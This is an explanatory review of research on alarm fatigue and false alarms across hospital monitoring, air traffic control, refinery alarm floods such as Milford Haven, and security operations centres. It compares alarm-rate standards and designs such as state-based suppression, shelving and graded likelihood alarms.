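In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30, although the group with 80 or more contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

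This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload or the patient's condition. A nurse whose restless patient sets off many alarms may also have more work to do. "Potentially critical" describes only the type of alarm. Nearly all the ward's alarms, including those of these types, needed no action, so a nurse who expected the next one to be unimportant would usually have been right.

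Members of the same group later studied 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that this time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no detectable effect on response time. The larger study weakens the case that a recent burst of unnecessary alarms slows nurses down. The researchers suggest that longer-term exposure may matter more.

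Other influences were easier to detect. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, had less than a year's experience, or had previously responded to an alarm from the same patient. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and got a little slower with each hour of the shift. The average response took seven minutes, but for actionable alarms it took less than one. That difference is reassuring and suggests that nurses could often tell which alarms mattered before they reached the bed, though the shorter time is based on at most 50 alarms.

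### Looking for a cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that warned controllers at five US facilities that two aircraft might come too close together. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long this took, and whether the aircraft came closer than the required separation.

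Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no sign that false alerts made controllers careless. Facilities with more false alerts did not have slower or fewer responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often started to deal with the problem before the alert sounded.

A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a small effect, and the facilities may have differed in other ways. But the study looked specifically at responses to true alerts, which is where a cry-wolf effect does harm. Counting all the alerts that controllers leave unanswered is much less informative. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of these were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62%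 of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances, but they used the lack of a response as one sign that an alert was a nuisance. Using that same lack of response as evidence that nuisance alerts had made controllers inattentive would be circular.

A false-alert rate of 47% is also fairly low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that gave 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. The false alerts came partly from a misalignment in how the system combined data on aircraft positions. Two true alerts were too few to measure how well controllers respond to them. The paper points out that if other kinds of warning use the same sound, controllers might start to disregard those too.

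### Independent evidence and understandable alarms

The controllers' main advantage was that they were already watching the traffic. In the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, a nurse outside the room typically received a text message that gave the room number and the word "monitor", but not which reading had crossed its limit or by how much.

Bayes' rule shows how much independent evidence can change the probability that an alert is true. Suppose only 10% of alerts are true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a controller sees that two planes are converging, and this is ten times as common with true alerts as with false ones, the odds rise to 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%. If the planes are flying apart, and this is ten times as common with false alerts, the probability falls to about 1%. The controller can answer most of the true alerts and ignore most of the false ones, while someone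 who hears only the alarm has to treat every alert as 10% likely to be true.

The evidence also has to be easy to get. In the gauge experiment, participants could check every alarm themselves, but the gauge was deliberately hard to read, and checking it took attention away from the joystick. That may be why the alarm still slowed them down.

Sometimes the independent source of information is another person. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* contrasts its findings with those from a children's hospital where nurses responded faster when parents were absent. This may be because a parent at the bedside would call for help if the child looked ill. In the paper's own study of a neonatal unit, however, many nurses reported responding faster when parents were present. Parents who can hear an alarm may also pressure nurses to answer it.

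A false alarm does less damage if the operator can see why it sounded. In a driving experiment by Lees and Lee, unnecessary but understandable warnings strengthened drivers' trust and compliance, while seemingly random ones weakened both. They classify alarms by whether the designer intended them to sound in that situation, whether the driver can predict them, and whether they are useful. Under this scheme, a driver who distrusts the system may ignore even a useful alarm if it seems inconsistent.

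Many of the false conflict alerts in the US records may have been understandable, because controllers could see the two aircraft that had triggered them. Wickens and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their result. A direct test would keep the number of false alerts the same and vary only how much of the traffic was visible to controllers.

### What "alarm fatigue" means

Hospital researchers usually describe slow responses to alarms as alarm fatigue. The term ordinarily means responding more slowly or weakly to alarms after many that needed no action, but definitions often include a cause as well. For example, *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) defines alarm fatigue as responding to many repeated or simultaneous alarms, which leads to desensitisation and less responsiveness. This definition combines the exposure, the mechanism and the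 result, and leaves out other mechanisms that could cause the same delay.

| Explanation | What slows the response | Which alarms should suffer | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Hearing the sound many times | All alarms that sound alike, true or false | Time away from the sound |
| Rational discounting | Learning that few alarms are true | Alarms of a type, or from a patient, that have usually been unnecessary | More accurate alarms |
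| Overload | Having too much to do | Those that seem least urgent, even if all are true | More staff or fewer tasks |

If a ward has hundreds of alarms per shift and all of them are true, desensitisation and overload could still slow the nurses down, but rational discounting would not. If another ward has one alarm a week and it is always false, only discounting would lead nurses to start ignoring it.

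The mechanisms can operate together. Nurses with only one patient respond faster, which suggests that workload matters. Nurses respond more slowly as a shift goes on, possibly because of tiredness, desensitisation or a growing backlog of tasks. Inexperienced nurses respond faster, perhaps because they have not yet learned how often alarms are unnecessary and so do not discount them, but they may also be more cautious or have easier patients.

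Data from three Swedish emergency departments are evidence against a general loss of sensitivity to alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm about a patient's vital signs and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. The median rose by one second with every 128 extra alarms per hour for severe alarms, and with every 4.8 for less severe ones. At those rates, 250 extra alarms per hour would add about 2 seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for less severe ones.

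Staff therefore seem to prioritise the alarms they consider urgent, as both discounting and overload would predict. They could still become desensitised to one sound, because severe and less severe alarms make different beeps. The less severe alarms also go quiet by themselves if readings return to normal, but staff still have to confirm them later, so a long confirmation time may mean that someone saw the patient was fine and didn't hurry to press the button. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true.

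In interviews, some of the Swedish staff described a cry-wolf effect, while others thought everyone still reacted quickly to severe alarms. A physician said that when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the physician may both leave an alarm unanswered because each thinks it is someone else's responsibility. None of the three mechanisms covers this problem.

### Why questionnaires can't separate the causes

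Much of the research measures alarm fatigue with questionnaires. For *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care*, Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026) surveyed 175 nurses at two Turkish hospitals. They added the answers to nine questionnaire items on stress from alarms, desensitisation and delayed responses into a single score from 0 to 36. A nurse who finds alarms very stressful but answers every one immediately could get the same score as a relaxed nurse who often ignores them, even though only the relaxed nurse's patients would face a delay.

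The average score was 15.5. Likos and Tanrıkulu take this to mean that the nurses experienced alarm fatigue, but they give no score at which fatigue begins. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites averages of 18.8 out of 35 and 26.4 out of 44 from two earlier studies of intensive-care nurses in China.

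The Turkish survey also asked about missed care, such as failing to help a child walk. Nurses with higher alarm fatigue scores tended to blame missed care more strongly on staffing, communication and materials. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.27, so fatigue scores accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in how strongly nurses blamed each reason. The survey can't show that alarms caused anyone to miss care, because these correlations don't measure how much care nurses missed, and a nurse who is unhappy with her unit might well report both more alarm fatigue and worse staffing.

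Interviews show better how nurses decide which alarms to answer. Liu and colleagues interviewed 20 nurses and managers at a Beijing hospital, and most said that their speed depended on the alarm's likely consequences. They also mentioned mental overload, confusing sounds and a lack of training. One nurse thought that junior colleagues respond late because they don't know what to do, but the Philadelphia researchers found the opposite when they filmed nurses. Hospitals may differ, but people's accounts of their own and their colleagues' speed are a weak substitute for measuring it.

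### What reviews establish about nurses and patients

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies from the past decade. Nurses reported headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and difficulty concentrating. In one study, 75% thought frequent and intense alarms increased their physical exhaustion, and 87% said alarms interfered with their ability to work. In another, 93% said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

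It is well established that many intensive-care nurses find alarms a burden. It is less clear how much of their exhaustion comes from alarms, because intensive care is demanding in other ways, and a nurse who is already burnt out may find the same alarms harder to bear. Bråberg and colleagues included studies regardless of quality, so the studies could agree and still share a weakness, such as relying on self-reports.

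The evidence of harm to patients consists mainly of individual cases. In one case the review describes, staff turned off a patient's alarms after an operation and did not turn them back on, and the patient died. In others, patients died after nurses failed to respond to alarms for a low heart rate. These cases show that a disabled or unanswered alarm can be fatal, but not how often this happens. It is also unclear how often exposure to unnecessary alarms is the cause, because staff can also forget to turn an alarm back on or be busy with another emergency. The review could not estimate the risk because it excluded studies that focused on patients.

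## Many fixed alarms at once in hospitals and control rooms

Operators usually have to deal with more than one alarm. A bedside monitor in intensive care can apply dozens of limits, and a refinery's control system can have thousands. People usually set each limit by weighing its missed events against its false alarms, but the operator has to respond to all the alarms together. The limits can therefore fail as a set even if each one is defensible.

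### How separate limits add up

Suppose a monitor has 20 limits, each guarding against a different danger, and each has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm in any hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

A unit with 16 such monitors would have about three false alarms an hour. To reduce the chance of a false alarm at each bed to 1%, every limit's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. With a d′ of 2, each limit would then detect only 10% of the dangerous events it was meant to detect, down from 37%.

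Extra limits also increase the harm from each false alarm, which is worse for a nurse who is already late responding to two other alarms than for one on a quiet night. Someone who sets a limit without considering the others will therefore tend to underestimate this harm and make the alarm too sensitive.

Errors often aren't independent either, because one disturbance can affect several signals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, show a recording of a patient who was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The movement produced what looked like a dangerously fast heart rhythm on six of the seven channels of the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. It also produced a reading of 162 breaths a minute, far above any sensible limit.

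A real condition can cross several limits too. Another patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, when the upper limit was 130. The monitor issued 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the heart rate, and alarms of all kinds averaged 211 an hour for six days. The staff already knew about the condition, but nobody raised the heart-rate limit to 150 or turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message. Those two changes would have stopped most of the alarms.

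### Counting every alarm for a month

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 about heart rhythm, 612,927 about vital signs outside their limits, and 791,632 about technical problems such as a loose electrode.

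Most of these were silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, with about 66 beds occupied on a typical day. That is one every eight minutes for each bed, so a nurse with two patients would have had one about every four minutes.

The largest group, 854,901 alarms, concerned premature ventricular contractions, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. In the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to fatal rhythms and treated the beats with drugs, so manufacturers built alarms to detect them. In 1989, a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but 24 years after the trial the monitors were still detecting them, although this hospital had set the alarms to make no sound.

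Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 audible alarms for six heart rhythms were true. They used all seven ECG channels and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen signals. Two of them separately rated the same sample of 300 alarms and agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm that pumps almost no blood) | 158 | 32% |
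| Ventricular tachycardia (fast run of abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (slower run of abnormal beats) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The 88.8% figure covers only these six alarm types, which made up about 0.5% of all alarms. One patient produced 5,725 alarms of these types, or 45% of them. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest would be false, so that patient alone doesn't explain the high rate of false alarms.

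Many of the true alarms didn't call for treatment. Guidelines at the time advised treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it caused symptoms or lasted at least 30 seconds. There were 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, and only 12 of the episodes lasted at least 30 seconds. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, so Drew and colleagues reject waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm.

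### What caused the false alarms

Poor ECG signals were a smaller problem than the researchers expected, and accompanied only about 9% of the false rhythm alarms. More often, a good signal was available but the monitor didn't use it. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven channels. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak signals on the limb channels but a strong enough one on the chest channel.

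Other false alarms occurred in patients known to have a pacemaker or a conduction fault called bundle branch block, either of which can cause the monitor to classify normal beats as abnormal. The monitors had a pacemaker mode, but staff had turned it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

The hospital's own default settings also contributed. The manufacturer had set accelerated ventricular rhythm to produce a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning. It sounded 4,361 times in the month for a rhythm that, according to guidelines, needs no treatment. The hospital made it silent again after the study, but these warnings were only about 1% of all audible alarms.

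Drew and colleagues could not count the dangerous rhythms that set off no alarm. They are confident that the monitors missed no lethal event, because several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests. This is somewhat reassuring about the sensors, but it doesn't show that the alarms gave staff a useful warning, because so many alarms were sounding anyway.

### More recent counts

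Alarms still appear to be frequent in counts from 2025 and 2026, though the counts come from different kinds of unit. In the Kenyan newborn unit that Masabo and colleagues studied, a typical baby had 9 audible alarms an hour, or about 216 a day. The most alarms for one baby in a single day was 2,179, including silent ones.

Johansson and colleagues found 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour in two Swedish emergency departments and 10 in a third. About 85% were technical alarms, which concern the equipment. A typical monitor had 11 to 15 alarms a day about the patient's condition and up to 89 about equipment. Improving the limits on vital signs would therefore have little effect on most of the alarms in these departments.

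*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of intensive care, reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in recent reviews. These figures show no clear improvement, but they can't rule it out because the studies define an unnecessary alarm differently. Repeating the San Francisco count in the same units would provide much better evidence.

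### Changing the defaults

The simplest remedy is to change the monitors' default alarm settings. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) did this in a 20-bed transplant and cardiac unit in Texas and reported the results in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*. They changed 17 settings, gave all 39 nurses extra training on the monitors, and compared the ten weeks before with the ten weeks after. Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day.

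Alarms fell mainly because the unit switched off several kinds completely, including those for pairs of premature beats; better limits contributed little. Eight of the kinds switched off fell together from 27.4 alarms per patient per day to 0.4, which accounts for 94% of the reduction. All the other alarms together fell only from 60.5 to 58.8. Oxygen alarms rose slightly, even though the monitors now averaged the readings over ten seconds.

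Switching off an alarm can be right if nobody would act on it. To compensate for the alarms it had removed, one team lowered the alarm limit for premature beats from ten to six per minute. As expected, that alarm then went off more often.

The nurses barely noticed an improvement. Of the 24 who completed both surveys, no more than six changed their view on any question about alarms, and half still wanted more training. They had moved to a new building and started using new monitors less than three months before the change, so they were still adjusting to both. But most of the 59 remaining alarms per day were of types they already dealt with, and blood pressure alone still caused 34.

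### Prompting nurses to adjust the limits

A default limit can't suit every patient, so Drew and colleagues proposed that monitors detect repeated alarms and offer the nurse the option of changing the limit. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested a program of this kind in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit. When a nurse pressed the silence button at the bedside, the program checked the last 30 minutes. If staff had silenced the same alarm five times, or if the reading had been outside its limit for more than 20% of that time, the program opened a window. The nurse could change the limit there or close the window without changing it.

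The alarms that the program covered fell by 4.7%, from 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour, or about four fewer per bed per day. Blood pressure alarms fell by 16%, breathing alarms by 12% and heart rate alarms by 9%, but oxygen alarms didn't change. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit and lengthened the delay, so there may have been less left to gain.

It isn't clear that the program caused even this small reduction. About 70% of the nurses who answered the survey said they rarely or never saw the window, and nurses were no more likely than before to say they often adjusted limits. The second period also fell in winter, when patients were sicker and so may have moved less and disturbed the sensors less. The researchers raise these possibilities themselves, although one of them worked for Philips, which makes the software.

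Nurses did report fewer unanswered alarms for patients who needed urgent attention. The share who had seen this happen at least sometimes in the past four weeks fell from 44% to 25%. But only 44 nurses answered the second survey, compared with 66 for the first, and most respondents took only one of the two.

Another kind of prompt, a reminder tool, may do more to change what nurses do. In the 2026 controlled study *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who had the tool adjusted alarm limits more often than those who didn't. More frequent adjustments help only if the new limits suit the patients better.

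### A trial in two neuroscience units

A comparison unit makes it easier to tell whether a change in settings caused a fall in alarms. Mammone's doctoral dissertation, *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (2014), studied two neuroscience intensive care units in San Francisco, comparing a month before a settings change with a month after it. One unit lowered its oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds, while the other kept its old settings.

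Low-oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 per patient per hour in the first unit and rose from 0.81 to 0.90 in the second. The 65% drop was somewhat larger than the 55% researchers had estimated for the same two changes by replaying recordings from surgical patients. Staff left the new settings in place almost all the time.

Mammone calls this a randomised clinical trial, but every patient in a unit had the same settings, so the trial compared just one unit with another. Any other change in either unit could have affected the result. Most of the effect was still probably real, because the drop was large and agreed with the replayed data.

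The dissertation concludes that the new settings reduced alarms safely, but its evidence for safety is much weaker than its evidence for the reduction. The first unit had four cardiac arrests and two cases in which a patient suddenly needed help to breathe in the six months before the change, and two arrests and one such case in the six months after. Even if the new settings had raised the true risk by half, the unit could easily have had these numbers by chance.

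To prevent false alarms, nurses in the same unit also cleaned and lightly roughened patients' skin each day and applied fresh, high-quality electrodes. They followed the routine about 85% of the time, but it didn't reduce loose-electrode alarms or false alarms about critical heart rhythms. This fits Drew and colleagues' finding that most false rhythm alarms occurred when the signal was adequate.

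### Letting nurses set the limits

Most hospitals in Israel have let only physicians set alarm limits. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that trained its intensive care nurses to set the limits themselves. They measured how often staff visibly reacted to a monitor alarm, even just by looking up.

In the children's unit, the share of alarms that got a reaction rose from 65% to 69%, which could easily be chance. The paper's summary gives the adult unit's rate as unchanged at 50%, but its detailed results show a fall from 64% to 45%, which is unlikely to be chance. The researchers had already excluded alarms they judged irrelevant, so nurses getting better at ignoring unimportant alarms is unlikely to explain the fall.

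The new authority may not have changed much in the adult unit, where the share of nurses who said they regularly set limits themselves rose from 10% to 17%. In the children's unit, that share rose from 10% to 50%. Nurses in both units mostly felt confident about setting limits, but the study didn't test whether patients had fewer unnecessary alarms as a result.

### Fewer alarms and safer patients

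*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications from 2019 to 2025. The reviewers found some reductions in noise and alarms but could not establish which approach worked best, or whether combining several worked better than using one. They found little direct evidence about whether the changes lasted or how they affected nurses' ability to monitor patients.

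The 13 publications provide less evidence than their number might suggest, because five were themselves reviews and two of the other eight reported on the same noise-reduction programme. That programme made the units slightly quieter, but the benefit had weakened by follow-up. The original studies of alarms mainly described how nurses cope with them. The evidence that new systems reduce false alarms came from an earlier review of seven studies.

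A lower alarm count is therefore a poor measure of success, since a hospital could eliminate every alarm by switching off the monitors. That doesn't mean hospitals should keep their present alarms. But reducing them may also delay important signals or require nurses to do more checking by hand, according to a 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*.

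A hospital can more safely remove an alarm if it knows the alarm would never change a patient's treatment, as with accelerated ventricular rhythm. Lowering an oxygen limit is harder to justify by counting alarms alone, because some low-oxygen alarms are urgent and others are unnecessary.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

In hospitals, alarms add up over the day. In an industrial plant, hundreds can arrive within minutes, because a fault in one piece of equipment soon disturbs everything connected downstream by pipes. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them.

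The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described it in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). A thunderstorm that morning disturbed several parts of the plant, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distilled crude oil. Staff shut down much of the plant but tried to keep running the catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

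A valve on the outlet of one vessel had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure-relief system into a drum below the flare. The drum overfilled, and the liquid broke a corroded pipe that was not designed to carry it. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

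In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act. Priority levels helped little because the system classed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority.

Many of the alarms in such a flood may be true. If a pump stops, for example, the flow falls, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each reading crosses a sensible limit. But an operator who knows that the pump has stopped already expects low flow, so they learn almost nothing from the low-flow alarm. Better sensors wouldn't prevent this, and moving the limits would mostly change the order in which the alarms sound.

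The alarm flood only partly explains the accident. The operators had hours to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. The HSE also blamed control screens that gave no overview of the process, a badly assessed change to the flare system, and the attempt to keep the unit running. It recommended displays that compare what goes into a part of the plant with what comes out. It also recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor, making the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish, and not relying on an operator's response to an alarm as the last line of defence.

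### How many alarms one operator can handle

Two guides give target rates for industrial alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, first published EEMUA 191 in 1999. In 2009, the International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2, which later became the basis for IEC 62682. The figures below are per operator.

| Situation | Guide | Acceptable or manageable | Too many |
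|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | EEMUA 191 | 1 every 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; 1 every 5 minutes is manageable | 1 every 2 minutes is probably too demanding; more than 1 a minute is very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | EEMUA 191 | Under 10 | 20 to 100 is hard to cope with; over 100 is excessive |
| Average day | ISA-18.2 | About 150 is very likely acceptable | About 300 is the most an operator can manage |
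| Any 10 minutes | ISA-18.2 | Up to 10 | More than 10 counts as a flood, which should occur in under 1% of ten-minute periods |

At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 128 alarms in ten minutes, nearly 13 times the ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood. The load in the San Francisco hospital was also heavy by the targets. A nurse's two patients would together have set off about 374 audible alarms a day, although two or more nurses would have shared these over the full day. The comparison is rough because a nurse can often check an alarm at a glance, while a plant operator may have to diagnose a fault.

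Both guides set separate targets for short periods because averages can hide a flood. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target of one every ten minutes. But if all 144 arrive in one hour, the operator can't keep up, and that hour is probably when the plant most needs attention.

The targets are based largely on engineering experience and on how long an operator needs to deal with an alarm. They help identify an overloaded control room, but meeting them doesn't show that the right alarms remain, because a plant could meet every target by deleting its most important alarms.

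### Three ways to hold alarms back

The first way is to make alarms depend on the state of the plant. A low-flow alarm makes sense when a pump should be running, but low flow is expected when staff have stopped the pump for maintenance. The control system can turn the alarm off in that state and back on when the pump restarts. Drew and colleagues propose something similar for atrial fibrillation, with a monitor that would sound when the rhythm starts or stops and stay quiet while it continues.

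Control systems can also suppress alarms for the expected consequences of a known fault. If a pump stops unexpectedly, the system sounds one alarm for the pump and holds back those for low flow and low pressure, so the operator doesn't have to work out the fault from a list of symptoms. Engineers have to determine in advance which alarms each fault will cause, and how soon.

Operators can also suppress an alarm by hand, which engineers call shelving. If a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm, for example, the operator can shelve the alarm for an hour while someone repairs the sensor. ISA-18.2 requires that operators can see which alarms are shelved and that the system restores them after a set time. Without a time limit, the next shift could mistake the silence for normal operation.

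State-based alarms and suppression by cause address the weakness that Klein and colleagues described, because they adjust to what is happening and what the operator already knows. They can also work during an alarm flood, when an operator has no time to decide which alarms to shelve. But they rely on engineers having foreseen the situation.

### Suppressing the wrong alarm

Suppose a pump failure usually sets off 12 alarms, and the control system keeps the one for the pump and suppresses the other 11. In one out of 200 failures, there is also a leak, and the only sign is a low tank level, whose alarm is suppressed. The rule removes about 2,200 redundant alarms for every leak it hides. If the liquid is flammable, the harm from that leak could far outweigh the benefit of fewer alarms.

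A narrower rule would work much better. The system could suppress ten of the alarms and always let the level alarm through. Or it could calculate how fast the level should fall when the pump stops and sound the alarm if it falls faster than that, so the operator would know that the pump failure didn't fully explain the drop. But this takes more engineering, and the calculation can be wrong.

A system's information about the state of the plant can also be wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was stuck shut. Suppressing alarms based on that signal might have hidden the ones that would have revealed the blockage. Checking the valve's position against the flow through it would reduce this risk, as would other methods that compare several signals.

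People can create the same danger by silencing an alarm to avoid annoyance. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the crew had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically. He said managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice. The bridge crew could still sound the alarm by hand, but this relied on someone doing so during an emergency.

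### Computer security

Analysts in computer security operations centres have similar problems. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, a company that sells detection software, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21, reports that many of the alerts analysts called false were nuisance alarms, set off by something legitimate such as an administrator running an unusual program. An analyst needs to know the organisation well to recognise them. Like control rooms, these centres group alerts that seem to come from one incident and suppress those from known, harmless activity. Unlike a refinery fault, however, an intruder who learns that the centre ignores alerts from a backup program can try to hide an attack behind it.

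## Graded alarms and thresholds that users set

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable the danger is, such as a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a likely one. Operators still see doubtful signals, marked as such, whereas engineers who suppress an alarm decide in advance that operators won't need it. Designers can also let operators set the threshold themselves. Both methods make a fixed trigger less rigid, but neither gives the machine any new information about the situation.

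### Two cut-offs on one reading

An ordinary alarm makes the same sound whether a reading is just past the limit or far past it, although a reading far past the limit is much more likely to mean danger. A likelihood alarm adds a second, higher cut-off, which gives the operator some indication of how far past the limit the reading is.

Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 1.8 takes 100 readings, 30 of them dangerous. The first cut-off is at −0.15, just below the average safe reading, and the second is at 1.9. Under signal detection theory, the readings divide as follows.

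| Reading | Signal | Safe | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.15 | None | 31 | 1 | 3% |
| −0.15 to 1.9 | Warning | 37 | 15 | 29% |
| Above 1.9 | Alarm | 2 | 14 | 88% |

With only the first cut-off, the operator would get 68 identical alarms, 43% of them true. The second cut-off splits these into 16 alarms that are nearly always right and 52 warnings that are usually wrong. The machine still misses one dangerous reading, interrupts 68 times, and has the same d′.

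A likelihood alarm differs from one graded by urgency. A collision warning that grows louder as the car gets closer to an obstacle indicates how soon the driver must act, while the system's estimate of the probability that the obstacle is there may stay the same throughout.

### Three stages in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin tested this design in 2014. They gave 60 participants two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to calculate how much of each chemical to order, with 15 seconds for each calculation. The other was to repair faulty containers as a quality-control system tested one container every eight seconds. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 each time they repaired a good container or let a faulty one pass.

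Half the participants had an ordinary alarm and half had a three-stage one (counting silence as a stage). Both systems signalled on the same 68 of 100 containers, but the three-stage system divided these signals into 52 warnings and 16 alarms, as in the table above. Half of each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

| Signal | Repaired, no check available | Checked first, when they could | Repaired without checking, when they could check |
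|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 67% | 92% | 1% |
| Warning | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Alarm from the three-stage system | 99% | 37% | 63% |

Without the picture, participants with the three-stage system made significantly fewer wrong decisions. Their response rates imply about 25 errors per 100 containers, compared with 37 for the ordinary alarm, if people chose at random which signals of each kind to answer. Someone who made a repair after every alarm and ignored every warning would have made only 18 errors, so participants still answered too many warnings.

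When participants could check, both groups made equally few errors. But those with the three-stage system made about nine fewer checks per 100 containers, which left them more time, and they completed more orders correctly. Checking meant opening a picture, which was quick and conclusive, and checks in a real plant are rarely both.

These results suggest that grading an alarm improves decisions mainly when the operator has no other evidence. In four experiments with 256 participants, Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored an ordinary alarm far less often when they had a way to check it. Making the check more laborious didn't remove this benefit, but giving participants a second task at the same time did affect it.

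Graded alarms have also worked well in a setting closer to real control rooms. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulation*, three-state alarms led to better performance and more trust among participants than two-state alarms did.

### A fourth stage or a stricter alarm

In 2020 the Berlin laboratory reported a test of whether a fourth stage would help further. Sixty students did a similar task, with a d′ of 1.7, faults in 30% of containers and no way to check. Each student used one of four systems, and the researchers told them beforehand how often each of its signals was right.

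| System | Share of signals that were true | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive ordinary alarm | 43% | Most answered only some alarms |
| Three-stage | Warning 29%, alarm 88% | Most answered some warnings and nearly all alarms |
| Four-stage | Lower warning 18%, upper warning 50%, alarm 88% | 10 of 14 ignored nearly all lower warnings; at least half answered nearly all upper ones |
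| Strict ordinary alarm | 69% | All answered the alarms and left the other containers alone |

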